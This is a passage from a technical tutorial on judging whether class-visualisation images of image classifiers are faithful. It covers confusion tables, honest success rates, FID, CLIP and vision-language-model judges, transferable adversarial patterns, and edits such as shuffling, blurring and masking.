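A rival class $k$ gains on the target class $c$ whenever $\nabla S_k^T \nabla S_c > \lVert \nabla S_c \rVert^2$. This requires the two classes to share features and the rival's logit to rise faster in response to them. For example, white fur might add 2 to the Maltese dog logit for every 3 it adds to the silky terrier logit. A search for a Maltese dog that adds fur more readily than a face will then produce an image classified as a silky terrier, even though the Maltese dog logit rises at every step.

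Shared features can also be whole objects, such as the monitor in most photographs labelled "desktop computer". If an image generated for that class shows a large monitor and a small case, the classifier may well label it "monitor", and a person might agree.

Another cause is that the Fourier and MACO searches in the table scored small random crops, while the tester scores the whole image. Stripes that look like tiger fur in a close-up become a fine, repetitive pattern when the full picture is shrunk to the same input size. This might explain the apiary and coral reef results, though two examples are too few to be sure. Fel and colleagues measured how crops and noise affect the target logit on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. The logit was 5.05 with both, 8.18 without the crops, and 11.7 with neither, but the images looked less natural as it rose.

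Misclassification is more common at higher resolution. When the images were 1,024 pixels wide instead of 224, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 29.43% to 2.10% on MACO images and from 21.30% to 3.43% on the Fourier method's images. ResNet-50 normally takes 224-pixel inputs, so the larger images must be shrunk to less than a quarter of their width, which removes detail that was visible in the crops. Görgün and colleagues nevertheless found the larger MACO images easier for people to read.

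Ordinary preprocessing can also cause the classifier to assign a generated image to another class. A common procedure resizes the image to 256 pixels on each side and keeps the central 224, discarding about 23% of its area. Ghiasi and colleagues show that without a constraint on position, most of the recognisable content can end up near the edges, where this crop may remove it. Saving the file can also clip extreme colours, which Yin and colleagues prevent by limiting the colour values during the search.

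The search may also have stopped too early. Fel and colleagues used 256 steps, Gustav and colleagues used 8,192, by which point their images had consistently stopped changing much, and Yin and colleagues used 20,000 for their main ImageNet images. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the methods take steps of different sizes. Yin and colleagues also have a faster version of DeepInversion that optimises images mostly at 112 pixels and then finishes at 224. In a comparison in the appendix to the VITAL paper, this version scored only 50.47% on ResNet-50 when it made images in batches of 64. The short final stage could explain that, although the same version scored 100% when it made images one at a time.

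### Finding the cause

The cheapest checks rule out technical faults, so they should come first.

1. Run real photographs through the same scoring code. If a ResNet-50 with a known accuracy of 76% gets 40%, the preprocessing is wrong and the labels of the synthesised images mean nothing yet.
2. Compare the label of the optimiser's final values with that of the saved file, to catch damage from saving, resizing or cropping.
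3. Score randomly transformed copies like those used in the search. If the target wins on most crops and loses on the whole image, the picture shows what the classifier responds to in close-up, and its label at full size is a side effect.
4. Continue the search for, say, four times as many steps, and plot the logits of the target and the winning rival. If the target is still catching up when the original run ends, the run was too short. Repeat this from several random starts.
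5. Repeat the search with the log-probability as the objective. If the target now wins, the classifier has some way to separate the two classes, and the logit objective did not require the search to find it.
6. Check whether the classifier also confuses real photographs of the target with the same rival.

A misclassification counts as a finding about the classifier if it persists after the first four checks and the same rival class scores highest from different starts. The fifth check narrows the finding by comparing objectives. If "monitor" scores higher than "desktop computer" under the logit objective but not under the log-probability, the two classes share strong evidence and the classifier can still tell them apart. It might do so using an adversarial pattern, so the log-probability image isn't necessarily the better picture of the class, and it makes sense to publish both images. If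 the rival scores higher under both objectives, either the classifier hardly distinguishes the classes or the search is stuck. The photographs in the sixth check help to decide which.

A success rate below chance is almost certainly a technical problem. Görgün and colleagues report a rate of 5.97% for the Fourier method in a test on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. It's hard to see how a working search for the target class could do worse than guessing, so the low rate seems much more likely to come from a mismatch between the search and the scoring than from a property of the classifier.

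### Reading a confusion table

A *confusion table* has a row for each target class and a column for each class that the classifier can assign. Each cell holds the share of the row's images that the classifier assigned to the column's class. The tester makes one table for synthesised images and another for photographs, using the same classifier and preprocessing, and compares them row by row.

Here is one invented row, for "Maltese dog", with three possible sets of synthesised images:

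| Classifier's answer | Photographs | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese dog | 80% | 55% | 30% | 30% |
| Lhasa | 10% | 25% | 2% | 2% |
| Silky terrier | 6% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Coral reef | 0% | 0% | 60% | 2% |
| All others | 4% | 5% | 6% | 64%, at most 2% each |

Set A exaggerates confusions that the classifier already makes. These images probably contain real evidence for small, long-haired dogs but lack the features that distinguish the breeds.

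In set B, most of the misclassified images for "Maltese dog" are assigned to "coral reef", an unrelated class. The coral reef column in the other rows shows whether this happens with other targets. If images for "teapot" and "canoe" are also assigned to coral reef, the method is producing a texture that the classifier labels as coral reef whatever the target. If only Maltese dog has the problem, its images deserve a closer look, because the classifier may associate something in them with reefs.

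Set C has no pattern. Unfinished searches and leftover noise are the obvious suspects, and the individual wrong labels aren't worth interpreting.

*Morphological Classification of Radio Galaxies with wGAN-supported Augmentation* (2022) used a generative model instead of activation maximisation. It trained a classifier only on real images of four types of radio galaxy and compared the classifier's confusion tables for real and generated images. The classifier labelled most generated images correctly, but it mistook two types, FRI and compact, for a third, FRII, more often than it did with real images. This suggests that the generator makes galaxies look slightly too much like FRII. The classifier confused bent galaxies with FRI slightly less often when the images were generated, so generated images can also be easier to classify than real ones.

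Resemblance between two classes doesn't fully explain why people or classifiers confuse their visualisations. Gustav and colleagues had four pathologists label real tissue and class visualisations. The pathologists often disagreed over visualisations of smooth muscle and of the connective tissue around a tumour. The researchers attribute the confusion to the similarity between these tissues, which both stain pink and contain spindle-shaped cells. Yet the pathologists had little trouble recognising muscle in the real images, so the visualisations must have lacked the cue that separates the two. For 11 types of cancer, the errors were closer to set C, with wrong labels spread widely and differing between pathologists. A tester can read a classifier's table in the same way as these human answers.

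With 1,000 classes, the full table has a million cells, and three images per class leave nearly all of them empty. Two summaries are more practical. One is the share of errors that fall on a class with which the classifier also confuses photographs of the target. The other is the effective number of wrong answers,

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big)$$

where $q_k$ is the share of all errors that fall on class $k$. If every error is "coral reef", $N$ is 1, and if the errors are spread evenly over 400 classes, it is 400. A high share of natural confusions points to set A, a low share with a small $N$ to set B, and a low share with a large $N$ to set C. For MACO on ResNet-50, 2,117 of the 3,000 images got the wrong label, and the two published examples are far too few to show which pattern they follow.

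If the method scores 100%, the table has no errors to read, and the tester has to fall back on the second-ranked classes.

### Discarded images and the rate to report

It is tempting to delete the misclassified images and show the rest. The trouble is that deletion can make almost any method look reliable. If each run succeeds 29.43% of the time, independently of the others, then three runs produce at least one success for 65% of classes, and ten runs for 97%. A gallery with one correctly classified image for nearly every class could therefore come from a method that fails 7 times in 10. (Real classes differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.)

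Deleting generated images that the classifier assigns to another class also changes which classes readers see. The missing classes are likely to be those that the classifier easily confuses with another class, or those with features that belong to another class, and an auditor most needs to know about these.

Some methods select images in this way even when nobody deletes any. *Verifying Design through Generative Visualization of Neural Activities* (2021) used a generator to make 1,500 images per class and classified them with a network trained on real images. The generator tended to produce images that were easy to classify and to avoid difficult ones. A confusion table for such a generator may look good partly because difficult images are underrepresented.

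The rate to report is the number of images that the classifier assigned to the target class, divided by the number of runs started. Failed and abandoned runs count in the denominator, which is another reason to fix the number of runs in advance. The classifier's accuracy on photographs belongs next to this rate, as does the number of classes for which every run failed, which an overall average can hide. A handful of runs is weak evidence for a single class, because a method that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

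The simplest honest rule for a gallery is to show the image from the first random start for every class, even when the classifier assigns it to another class, and to print the classifier's prediction underneath.

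## Other classifiers and image statistics as judges

Every score so far has come from the source classifier, whose gradients also shaped the image. A judge that wasn't used to make the image can avoid this circularity. If a "bee" image exploits a flaw in one ResNet-50's weights, there is no particular reason to expect another network to label it "bee" too. Both networks should give that label to an image with wings and a striped body.

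An outside judge's result is informative because unfaithful images fail more often than faithful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge recognises 60% of faithful images and 10% of unfaithful ones. By Bayes' rule, a tester who was 50% sure that an image was faithful should be 86% sure if it passes and 31% sure if it fails. The real recognition rates depend heavily on what the judge and the source classifier have in common.

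### Three scores for class visualisations

Fel and colleagues proposed three scores along with MACO. They computed the scores from 500 images, each made for one ImageNet class, and compared MACO with the Fourier method and a search over pixels.

The *plausibility* score measures how far a visualisation is from real photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. The version they report uses the single nearest photograph, so it amounts to

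$$d(I) = \min_{x \in D_c} \lVert h(I) - h(x) \rVert$$

where $h$ gives the activations and $D_c$ is the set of photographs of class $c$. Lower is better. If the layers belong to the source classifier, as the description suggests, this score does not involve an outside judge at all.

The *Fréchet inception distance*, or FID, compares a whole set of generated images with a set of photographs, using features from the Inception-v3 classifier. A lower score is again better.

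*Transferability* is the share of images for which another classifier $J$ ranks the target class first:

$$T_J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_k S^J_k(I_i) = c_i\Big]$$

The paper reports this for six judges: MobileNet, VGG16, Xception, EfficientNet, ConvNeXt and DenseNet. The table gives their average.

| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
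| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | Pixel search | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID | MACO | 230.68 | 241.68 | 312.66 |
| | Fourier | 250.25 | 257.81 | 318.15 |
| | Pixel search | 247.12 | 268.59 | 346.41 |
| Transferability | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

MACO does best on every score, but its lead varies widely. On ResNetV2, its FID is less than 2% below the Fourier method's, while its transferability is more than twice as high. The judges also differ widely, which the averages don't show. For the Fourier images made from FlexiViT, Xception recognised 61% and EfficientNet only 25%, so a test using just one of these judges could have produced either figure.

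Plausibility scores have no fixed scale, so only comparisons within one experiment mean much. In another experiment in the same paper, MACO scores 571.68 on FlexiViT instead of 1,473, and the Fourier method scores 673.3 instead of 1,815. This is the experiment in which the target logit rose and FID worsened from 208.1 to 324.5 as the researchers removed the random crops and the noise.

Fel and colleagues say that none of the three scores is sufficient alone and that only the combination gives a fuller assessment. They excluded methods with a learned image prior because such a prior would automatically produce good FID and plausibility scores.

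### How FID works

A program computes FID in three steps.

1. It passes every photograph and every generated image through Inception-v3 and keeps the 2,048 numbers from the layer before the logits.
2. For each of the two sets, it calculates the mean $\mu$ of these numbers and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
3. It treats each set as a multidimensional bell curve and calculates the distance between the two curves:

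$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscript $r$ denotes real photographs, $g$ denotes generated images, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the feature has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3 in photographs, and mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1 in generated images, FID is $0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13$.

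FID pooled over all classes ignores the target labels, which matters for class visualisation. If the target labels of a thousand images were shuffled, so that a bee image was now labelled as a zebra, FID would stay the same, while transferability would fall sharply.

FID also depends on the number of images. Sampling noise adds about $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g)/n$ to the first term, so a small set scores worse than a large one from the same method. Researchers usually use 50,000 images. With 500, the covariance matrix of 2,048 features can't have full rank, so the FIDs in the table above can only be used to compare methods with the same number of images.

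FID depends on the network that supplies the features. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) point out that Inception's features are only one linear step away from its ImageNet logits. They took faces from an image generator and selected a subset in which Inception's top predictions, such as "seat belt" and "bow tie", were as common as in real photographs of faces. This selection lowered FID by 11.3% without changing any image. FID fell by 8.5% with features from ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, but by only 0.7% with features from CLIP or from SwAV, which learns without class labels.

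FID measures differences in feature means and covariances, much like DeepInversion's own penalty, so it favours methods that match feature statistics, as DeepInversion and VITAL do. If the source classifier also supplies the features for FID, the score mostly measures whether the search reached its own objective.

### CLIP as the judge

Görgün and colleagues used CLIP as an outside judge. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text, and training brings the lists for matching pictures and captions close together. CLIP can therefore classify pictures without training on the classes (*zero-shot* classification).

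For every ImageNet class, the researchers put the name into 80 templates, such as "a photo of a bee" and "a picture of a bee", and averaged the 80 text vectors into one vector $t_k$. CLIP's prediction for an image with vector $v$ is then

$$\arg\max_k \; \frac{v^T t_k}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert t_k \rVert}$$

The CLIP model was ViT-B/32, and the baseline was its performance on correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The table shows how often CLIP's top prediction was the target class.

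| Images | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-base | DenseNet-121 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.11% | 65.66% | 70.64% | 64.78% | 65.83% |
| VITAL | 66.62% | 63.53% | 58.70% | 68.17% | 55.97% |
| DeepInversion | 29.90% | – | 10.00% | – | – |
| MACO | 12.87% | 7.20% | 9.33% | 3.93% | 17.53% |
| Fourier | 6.73% | 2.77% | 4.87% | 1.67% | 10.30% |

VITAL's 66.62% on ResNet-50 is close to the score for real photographs, where CLIP's first choice is correct about 69% of the time. The right class is among CLIP's top five for 92% of the photographs, so many of its errors are probably confusions between similar classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, so even the Fourier images contain a good deal of information about their classes.

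On ViT-L-16, VITAL's images score higher than the photographs. This may be because an image built from 50 reference photographs is more typical and less cluttered than most single photographs, so the higher score doesn't show that VITAL's images are more faithful.

The DeepInversion result depends heavily on batch size. CLIP recognised the target class in 4.73% of images made one at a time and 29.90% of those made in batches of 64. ResNet-50, the source classifier, assigned all the images in both sets to the target class, so its accuracy could not have revealed this difference.

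CLIP's results cannot replace human judgements, though. CLIP recognised only 1.60% of the 1,024-pixel MACO images, which the researchers had found easier to read than the 224-pixel ones.

MACO's 12.87% is also far below the 91% that its ResNetV2 images averaged on six other classifiers. Much of the gap probably comes from the set-up, in which even the source classifier recognised under a third of the MACO images. CLIP may also be stricter than the classifiers, but testing this requires running both kinds of judge on the same images.

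### When the scores disagree

The results for DenseNet-121 are the best illustration of why one score is not enough.

| Method | Source accuracy | FID, DenseNet-121 features | FID, ResNet-50 features | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 100% | 0.20 | 93.26 | 10.00% |
| VITAL | 99.93% | 0.27 | 79.40 | 58.70% |
| MACO | 9.20% | 1.80 | 418.60 | 9.33% |
| Fourier | 15.53% | 1.63 | 409.89 | 4.87% |

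DenseNet-121 classifies every DeepInversion image correctly, and the images' FID of 0.20 is the lowest Görgün and colleagues report for any method and classifier. But CLIP recognises only one in ten of them. That is hardly more than it recognises of the MACO images, most of which DenseNet-121 misclassifies.

The FID of 0.20 is much less impressive than it looks because it was computed with DenseNet-121's own features, whose statistics DeepInversion had matched during the search. (The paper's main text says that all its FIDs use ResNet-50 features, but the appendix lists the two versions separately, and 0.20 belongs to DenseNet-121.) With ResNet-50 features, VITAL has a lower FID than DeepInversion. The DenseNet-121 FIDs are also small for all four methods because of the scale of that network's features. Halving every feature would divide FID by four without changing the images, so 0.20 can't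 be compared with DeepInversion's 35.76 on ResNet-50.

The DeepInversion images might show objects too distorted for CLIP to recognise, or patterns that carry class information only for networks trained on ImageNet labels. Their FID in ResNet-50 features is fairly close to VITAL's, which fits the second explanation but can't confirm it, because FID doesn't use labels. Classifying the images with ResNet-50 would help, but the paper does not report that test.

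### Adversarial patterns that transfer

A separate classifier can assign an image to the target class because of an adversarial pattern rather than because the image shows that class. Such patterns often *transfer*, meaning that a pattern made to change one network's output also changes another's. The best-known explanation comes from a relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

The researchers trained the new classifier on two versions of the altered and relabelled photographs. In one version, they chose each new class at random, so the visible object did not help predict the label. In the other, they gave every class a fixed replacement, so the visible object was misleading. If dog photographs were always relabelled "cat", a network that learned to recognise visible dogs would call them cats and fail on real photographs.

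| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The figures are accuracies on ordinary test photographs with their true labels. The new classifier reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, even though the objects in its training images were misleading. Ilyas and colleagues call the invisible but predictive patterns it learned *non-robust features*, because a small change to the image can remove or reverse them.

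This would explain transfer, since two networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn similar non-robust features. To check, the researchers trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The more an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial patterns fooled it. This is a worry for class visualisation, because an image that looks like static can get the label "bee" from several ImageNet classifiers at once.

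*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), collects six comments on the experiment. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran independently reproduced its central result. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that faint traces of ordinary, robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random version. He found no evidence of such leakage in the fixed version, so that version is the stronger evidence. Nakkiran constructed adversarial patterns that did not transfer between classifiers, so predictive features can't explain all adversarial patterns.

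Crawford and colleagues later separated the two kinds more systematically by testing each pattern on four copies of the attacked network trained from different random starts. After the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, 86% of the images with patterns selected not to transfer went back to their original label, while ordinary adversarial images kept the target label 95% of the time. The researchers also found that weak attacks often exploited quirks of one set of weights, while stronger ones mostly used predictive features.

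A visualisation search usually applies random shifts or crops and has no limit on how much it may change the image. Both suggest that it will mostly find predictive patterns that transfer to other classifiers. If so, another ImageNet classifier is a weaker safeguard for class visualisations than for small adversarial changes, though nobody seems to have measured this directly.

### Choosing a judge

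A judge with a different architecture but the same training photographs and labels may therefore share many of the source's invisible features. Changing the training objective may help more. Li, Wang and colleagues built one set of images that kept only non-robust features and another that kept only robust ones (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, 2023). They trained networks on each set with different objectives, then measured how well a linear classifier could use what the networks had learned. The table gives accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, as a share of the accuracy the same objective achieved with ordinary photographs.

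| Training objective | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Remove noise (diffusion) | 86.1% | 14.1% |
| Match altered copies of one picture (contrastive) | 77.5% | 7.4% |

Non-robust features were useful for learning from labels but nearly useless for other kinds of learning. Adversarial patterns also hardly transferred between networks with different objectives. CLIP, whose objective is also contrastive, therefore probably ignores most of these patterns. This is not certain, because CLIP matches pictures with captions and the experiment did not include it.

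Each kind of judge rules out something different:

| Judge | What it shares with an ImageNet source | What a rejection suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, retrained from another random start | Architecture, photographs, labels | The image exploits a quirk of one set of weights |
| Another ImageNet classifier | Photographs, labels | The image may depend on the source's architecture |
| Network trained on ImageNet without labels, plus a linear classifier | Photographs | The pattern may matter only to networks that learn from labels |
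| CLIP or a vision-language model | Little, apart from the class names | The image lacks evidence that the judge connects with the name |

The rows are most useful when read together. If retrained copies and other ImageNet classifiers accept an image but CLIP rejects it, the image probably contains something that classifiers learn from ImageNet photographs, whether an invisible pattern or a background. If even the retrained copies reject it, the image is weak evidence of how that kind of classifier handles photographs.

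Every judge needs a baseline from photographs and a check for false alarms. If a judge gives the label "bee" to many images made for other classes, that label is weaker evidence that an image shows a bee. The tester should choose the judges, like the number of runs, before seeing the results. A judge that helped to make the images, as CLIP does in Stable Diffusion, is not independent.

### Faithful images that a judge rejects

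A rejection can also mislead, because the source classifier may rely on an odd cue, such as the grass around sheep. CLIP would probably reject the image of a bird feeder that Neuhaus and colleagues obtained for "hummingbird", even though the image accurately shows a cue the source classifier had learned.

Another ImageNet classifier might accept the feeder, because it learned from the same photographs. A more independent judge is better at catching adversarial patterns, but it is also more likely to reject images like this one, which accurately show a classifier's peculiarities.

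Li and colleagues' results raise the same problem. They argue that non-robust features are shortcuts rather than real features, because they have little use outside supervised learning. But a supervised source classifier may well use those shortcuts on photographs, so an image full of them could be faithful to that classifier even if CLIP does not recognise the class and every human viewer sees only noise.

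Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores have this limit. A visualisation may have to depart from the statistics of natural images to reveal a spurious feature, and it would then score worse. Combining their scores does not remove the limit, because they all improve with resemblance to the target class.

Recognition by an outside judge tests recognisability directly but faithfulness to the source classifier only indirectly. The test is strongest when the synthesis method has no class knowledge of its own. If a search with a weak prior produces an image that CLIP identifies as a bee out of 1,000 classes, the class information almost certainly came from the source classifier. The classifier may still not rely on every visible part of the bee.

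### Vision-language models as judges

Recent studies judge the images with *vision-language models*, which answer questions about pictures in words. Unlike CLIP with a fixed list of labels, these models can name something nobody listed, such as a feeder.

The closest work to class visualisation is *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* by Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026). They synthesised images whose activations inside Gemma 3, a vision-language model, matched those for a word such as "Jupiter". They then showed each image to GPT-5, which had not been used in the synthesis, and collected ten answers to each of two questions. One question was simply what was in the image, and the other named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?". They used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to check whether each answer mentioned the target.

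For images made from Gemma's first layer, the hint raised the share of animals GPT-5 recognised from about 45% to just over 50%. For seasons, it raised the share from virtually zero to about 70%. A random guess among the four seasons would be right a quarter of the time. The researchers think the hint helps GPT-5 interpret content that is present but unclear. This is plausible, but a tester should report the rates both with and without the hint.

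Some of the images contained written words describing the target instead of a picture of it. Many of the successes for objects and cities without a hint seem to have relied on such text. A judge that can read would pass an image with "kettle" written on it, so a tester should check whether the judge relied on the text. The researchers also say that GPT-5 recognised many images that people would not easily recognise. They add that a failure does not prove the model lacks the information, since the search may not have found a good image.

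Yes-or-no questions can also bias a judge towards saying yes. *Pristine Models* (2026), which tests whether image generators still produce restricted content, found this bias when its judge, a Qwen3.5 model, was asked about one category at a time. The researchers instead listed all the categories at once, told the model to select none unless there was clear visual evidence, and had it check its answer before finalising it. A test of class visualisations can similarly list the target among many other classes, with a "none of these" option.

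The judge also needs testing. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), GPT-5.4 described what units in a vision network respond to. To validate these descriptions, the researchers had the model predict the units' responses to ten images it had not seen. Its predictions were meaningfully better than chance over five trials with 100 units each.

A judge's description of an image can also be tested on the source classifier. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) scores a description of an internal feature by generating images from the description with a diffusion model and measuring how strongly they activate the feature. Similarly, if a judge describes a visualisation of the hummingbird class as "a red bird feeder", the tester can collect or generate pictures of feeders without birds and measure the hummingbird logit. A high logit would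 show that the classifier treats feeders alone as evidence for the class, even though the judge saw no hummingbird in the visualisation.

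## Telling object, texture, background and adversarial evidence apart

If CLIP doesn't recognise a synthesised bee image as a bee, the tester doesn't know what raised the source classifier's bee score. It could be the striped body, the fuzzy surface, the flowers in the background or a pattern people can't see. The most direct way to find out is to change one thing in the image and run it through the source classifier again. This is less circular than checking the classifier's confidence on the original image, because the search never optimised the edited copy.

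### Measuring the effect of an edit

Confidence barely moves near 100%, so the tester should record logits. If only one rival class matters, an edit that cuts the margin from 10 to 6 removes 40% of the lead but leaves the confidence at 99.75%. The tester can express what survives an edit as a fraction:

$$r = \frac{S_c(E(I)) - s_0}{S_c(I) - s_0}$$

Here $E(I)$ is the edited image and $s_0$ is the mean target logit for photographs of other classes. If a bee image has a bee logit of 14, its edited copy has 5, and photographs of other classes average 2, then $r$ is 3/12, or 0.25.

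To interpret this number, the tester needs to make the same edit to real photographs of bees. If the photographs also keep about a quarter of their score, the drop shows only that the edit is very destructive. If they keep 80%, the synthesised image depends much more than the photographs do on what the edit removed, which is a reason to doubt that the image is faithful.

### Shuffling patches

A program shuffles an image by cutting it into a grid of squares and putting them back in random order. Each square keeps its texture, but any outline larger than a square breaks up. *The Shape of Events* (2026) calls this a widely adopted test and notes that a network that depends on texture keeps fairly high accuracy when the squares are large. Burgert and colleagues used a three-by-three grid to disrupt an object's overall shape and a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape. On an image 224 pixels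 wide, those squares are about 75 and 37 pixels wide.

If the score stays high after the image is cut into squares and shuffled, this suggests that the classifier is responding to texture or small parts. But the image may instead contain several small bees, each complete within one square, or the search may have used small random crops, which favour images with evidence for the class in every region. Shuffling smaller squares helps to rule out the small bees, but not the effect of the crops.

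A drop in score after shuffling is also ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues point out that shuffling can mix pieces of the object with pieces of the background and creates abrupt edges where the squares meet. They used grid distortion instead, which warps the image without cutting it up. Networks also differ in how well they classify shuffled images. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025), most networks did well, but the Inception and VGG networks, among others, did not, so the researchers rejected shuffling as a way to isolate texture. If shuffling lowers a VGG network's score for its synthesised bee image, it may well lower the score for photographs of bees too.

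*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses a stricter design. Each pair of images contains the same 16 square patches, arranged to form an object of one category in the first image and of another category in the second. A classifier can get both right only by using the arrangement. This tests the classifier, not a visualisation, but the result helps in interpreting visualisations. If a classifier does badly on such pairs, a visualisation with scrambled parts may accurately show how it recognises the class.

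### Blurring and removing fine detail

Blurring an image weakens fine waves much more than broad ones. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ multiplies the strength of a wave $L$ pixels long by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/L^2}$. With $\sigma = 1$, a wave 32 pixels long keeps 98% of its strength, while one 2 pixels long keeps less than 1%. People hardly notice this blur. If it removes most of a synthesised image's target-class score but little of a photograph's, the synthesised image's score probably came from a fine pattern that people couldn't see.

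However, blurring also removes real texture, such as fur, which is why Jiang and colleagues use Gaussian blur to measure how much classifiers need texture. Burgert and colleagues used a *bilateral filter*, which averages only neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so it smooths surfaces while preserving strong outlines. Under this filter, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on photographs, about the same as the 83% it kept when they cut each image into nine squares and shuffled them. A synthesised image that loses nearly all of its target-class score under the filter therefore depends on fine detail more than photographs usually do with this network.

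A class score that stays high after the image is blurred doesn't rule out an adversarial pattern. Such patterns can be broad, especially if the search blurred or shifted the image at every step, because this favours patterns that withstand those changes.

### Removing repeated elements

Nguyen and colleagues generated fooling images with an indirect encoding that tends to produce repeated patterns whether or not they raise the network's confidence. To test whether the copies contributed to that confidence, they erased some of the repeated elements by hand and ran the images through the network again. In many images the confidence fell, but only slightly.

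The extra copies were therefore evidence for the class, though the remaining copies were nearly enough without them. The researchers compare this with earlier class visualisations in which a fox's ears appeared all over the picture. They argue that a network that had learned a fox's global structure should give a lower score to an image with many pairs of ears. Since the score rises instead, they conclude that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than whole objects.

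The result is suggestive, but it is based on confidence, which may barely change even when the logit falls a lot. A small drop in confidence also doesn't show what kind of evidence each copy contains, since an image of four complete bees would probably lose little confidence if someone erased three of them. To identify the evidence, the tester has to edit the last copy as well, for instance by erasing the wings or scrambling the body.

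### Masking the object or the background

Masking means covering part of the image. If the bee score stays high when the tester covers the bee, the background must contain evidence for the class. If it stays high when the tester covers everything else, the bee alone is enough to produce the score. Both can happen with the same image when the object and the background are each sufficient, so covering only one can make the covered part look irrelevant.

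The choice of covering matters. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, decided against black patches because classifiers have not trained on images with black regions, so a lower score could come from the strangeness of the patch rather than from the missing content. They added random noise to the region instead:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $z$ is the noise, $m$ is a mask with values between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ sets the noise's strength. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a person can still see the content, so a large fall suggests the classifier is sensitive to that region in a way people are not. For the same reason, a small fall doesn't prove the region is unimportant.

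A mask that follows the object's outline also leaves its shape visible, as when a bee is replaced by a bee-shaped black patch. A rectangular or soft-edged mask avoids this. Many class visualisations have no clear boundary between object and background, so whoever draws the mask should do so before seeing any scores.

The edits are more informative together than separately. The table gives the pattern to expect when an image contains only one kind of evidence.

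| Evidence | Shuffle into small squares | Blur slightly | Mask the object | Mask the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape of the object | Falls | Survives | Falls | Survives |
| Texture of the object | Survives | Falls if the texture is fine | Falls | Survives |
| Background | Survives if it is a texture such as grass | Usually survives | Survives | Falls |
| Fine adversarial pattern | Varies | Falls | Falls partly | Falls partly |

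Fine texture and fine adversarial patterns are the hardest to tell apart. One test is to subtract a blurred copy of a synthesised bee image from the original and add the difference to an unrelated photograph, say of a teapot. If the classifier now labels the photograph "bee" while people see an ordinary teapot, the pattern is adversarial. If people see a fuzzy or striped teapot, it is texture.

### Texture as real evidence

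If these edits show that an image's score comes from texture, the image may still accurately show what the classifier responds to, because classifiers often give object labels to pure texture.

Hoak and McDaniel (2024), in *Explorations in Texture Learning*, ran 5,640 texture images through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The images came from a collection sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as "bubbly" and "scaly", without reference to ImageNet's classes. For each kind, they calculated the share of images that the classifier assigned to each object class.

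| Texture | Most common label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | Honeycomb | 73.1% |
| Cobwebbed | Spider web | 65.5% |
| Striped | Zebra | 38.1% |
| Dotted | Bib | 24.8% |
| Polka-dotted | Bib | 24.7% |
| Scaly | Honeycomb | 13.5% |

The link between dots and bibs is the most useful one for a tester. The researchers looked through ImageNet's training photographs of bibs and easily found several with polka dots. A "bib" visualisation covered in dots might therefore be faithful, though an outside judge would probably reject it. By contrast, the classifier did not link scales strongly to any fish or reptile, so if a visualisation of a snake shows scales, the tester can't assume that the scales alone produce the score.

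Some of these images are not pure texture. The honeycombed ones range from bathroom tiles to actual honeycombs, so some of the 73.1% is ordinary object recognition. The classifier also tends to give the same few labels to many kinds of texture. "Velvet" is among the three most common labels for 19 of the 47 kinds, so if the label for a bee image changes to "velvet" after shuffling, that change is not evidence about bees.

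Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, repeated the experiment with 362,880 synthetic images of 56 textures. ResNet-50 gave over 25,000 of them a confidence at or close to 100%. That is only about 7% of the images, but nobody had optimised them against the classifier. They also proposed a score for the link between texture $i$ and class $j$:

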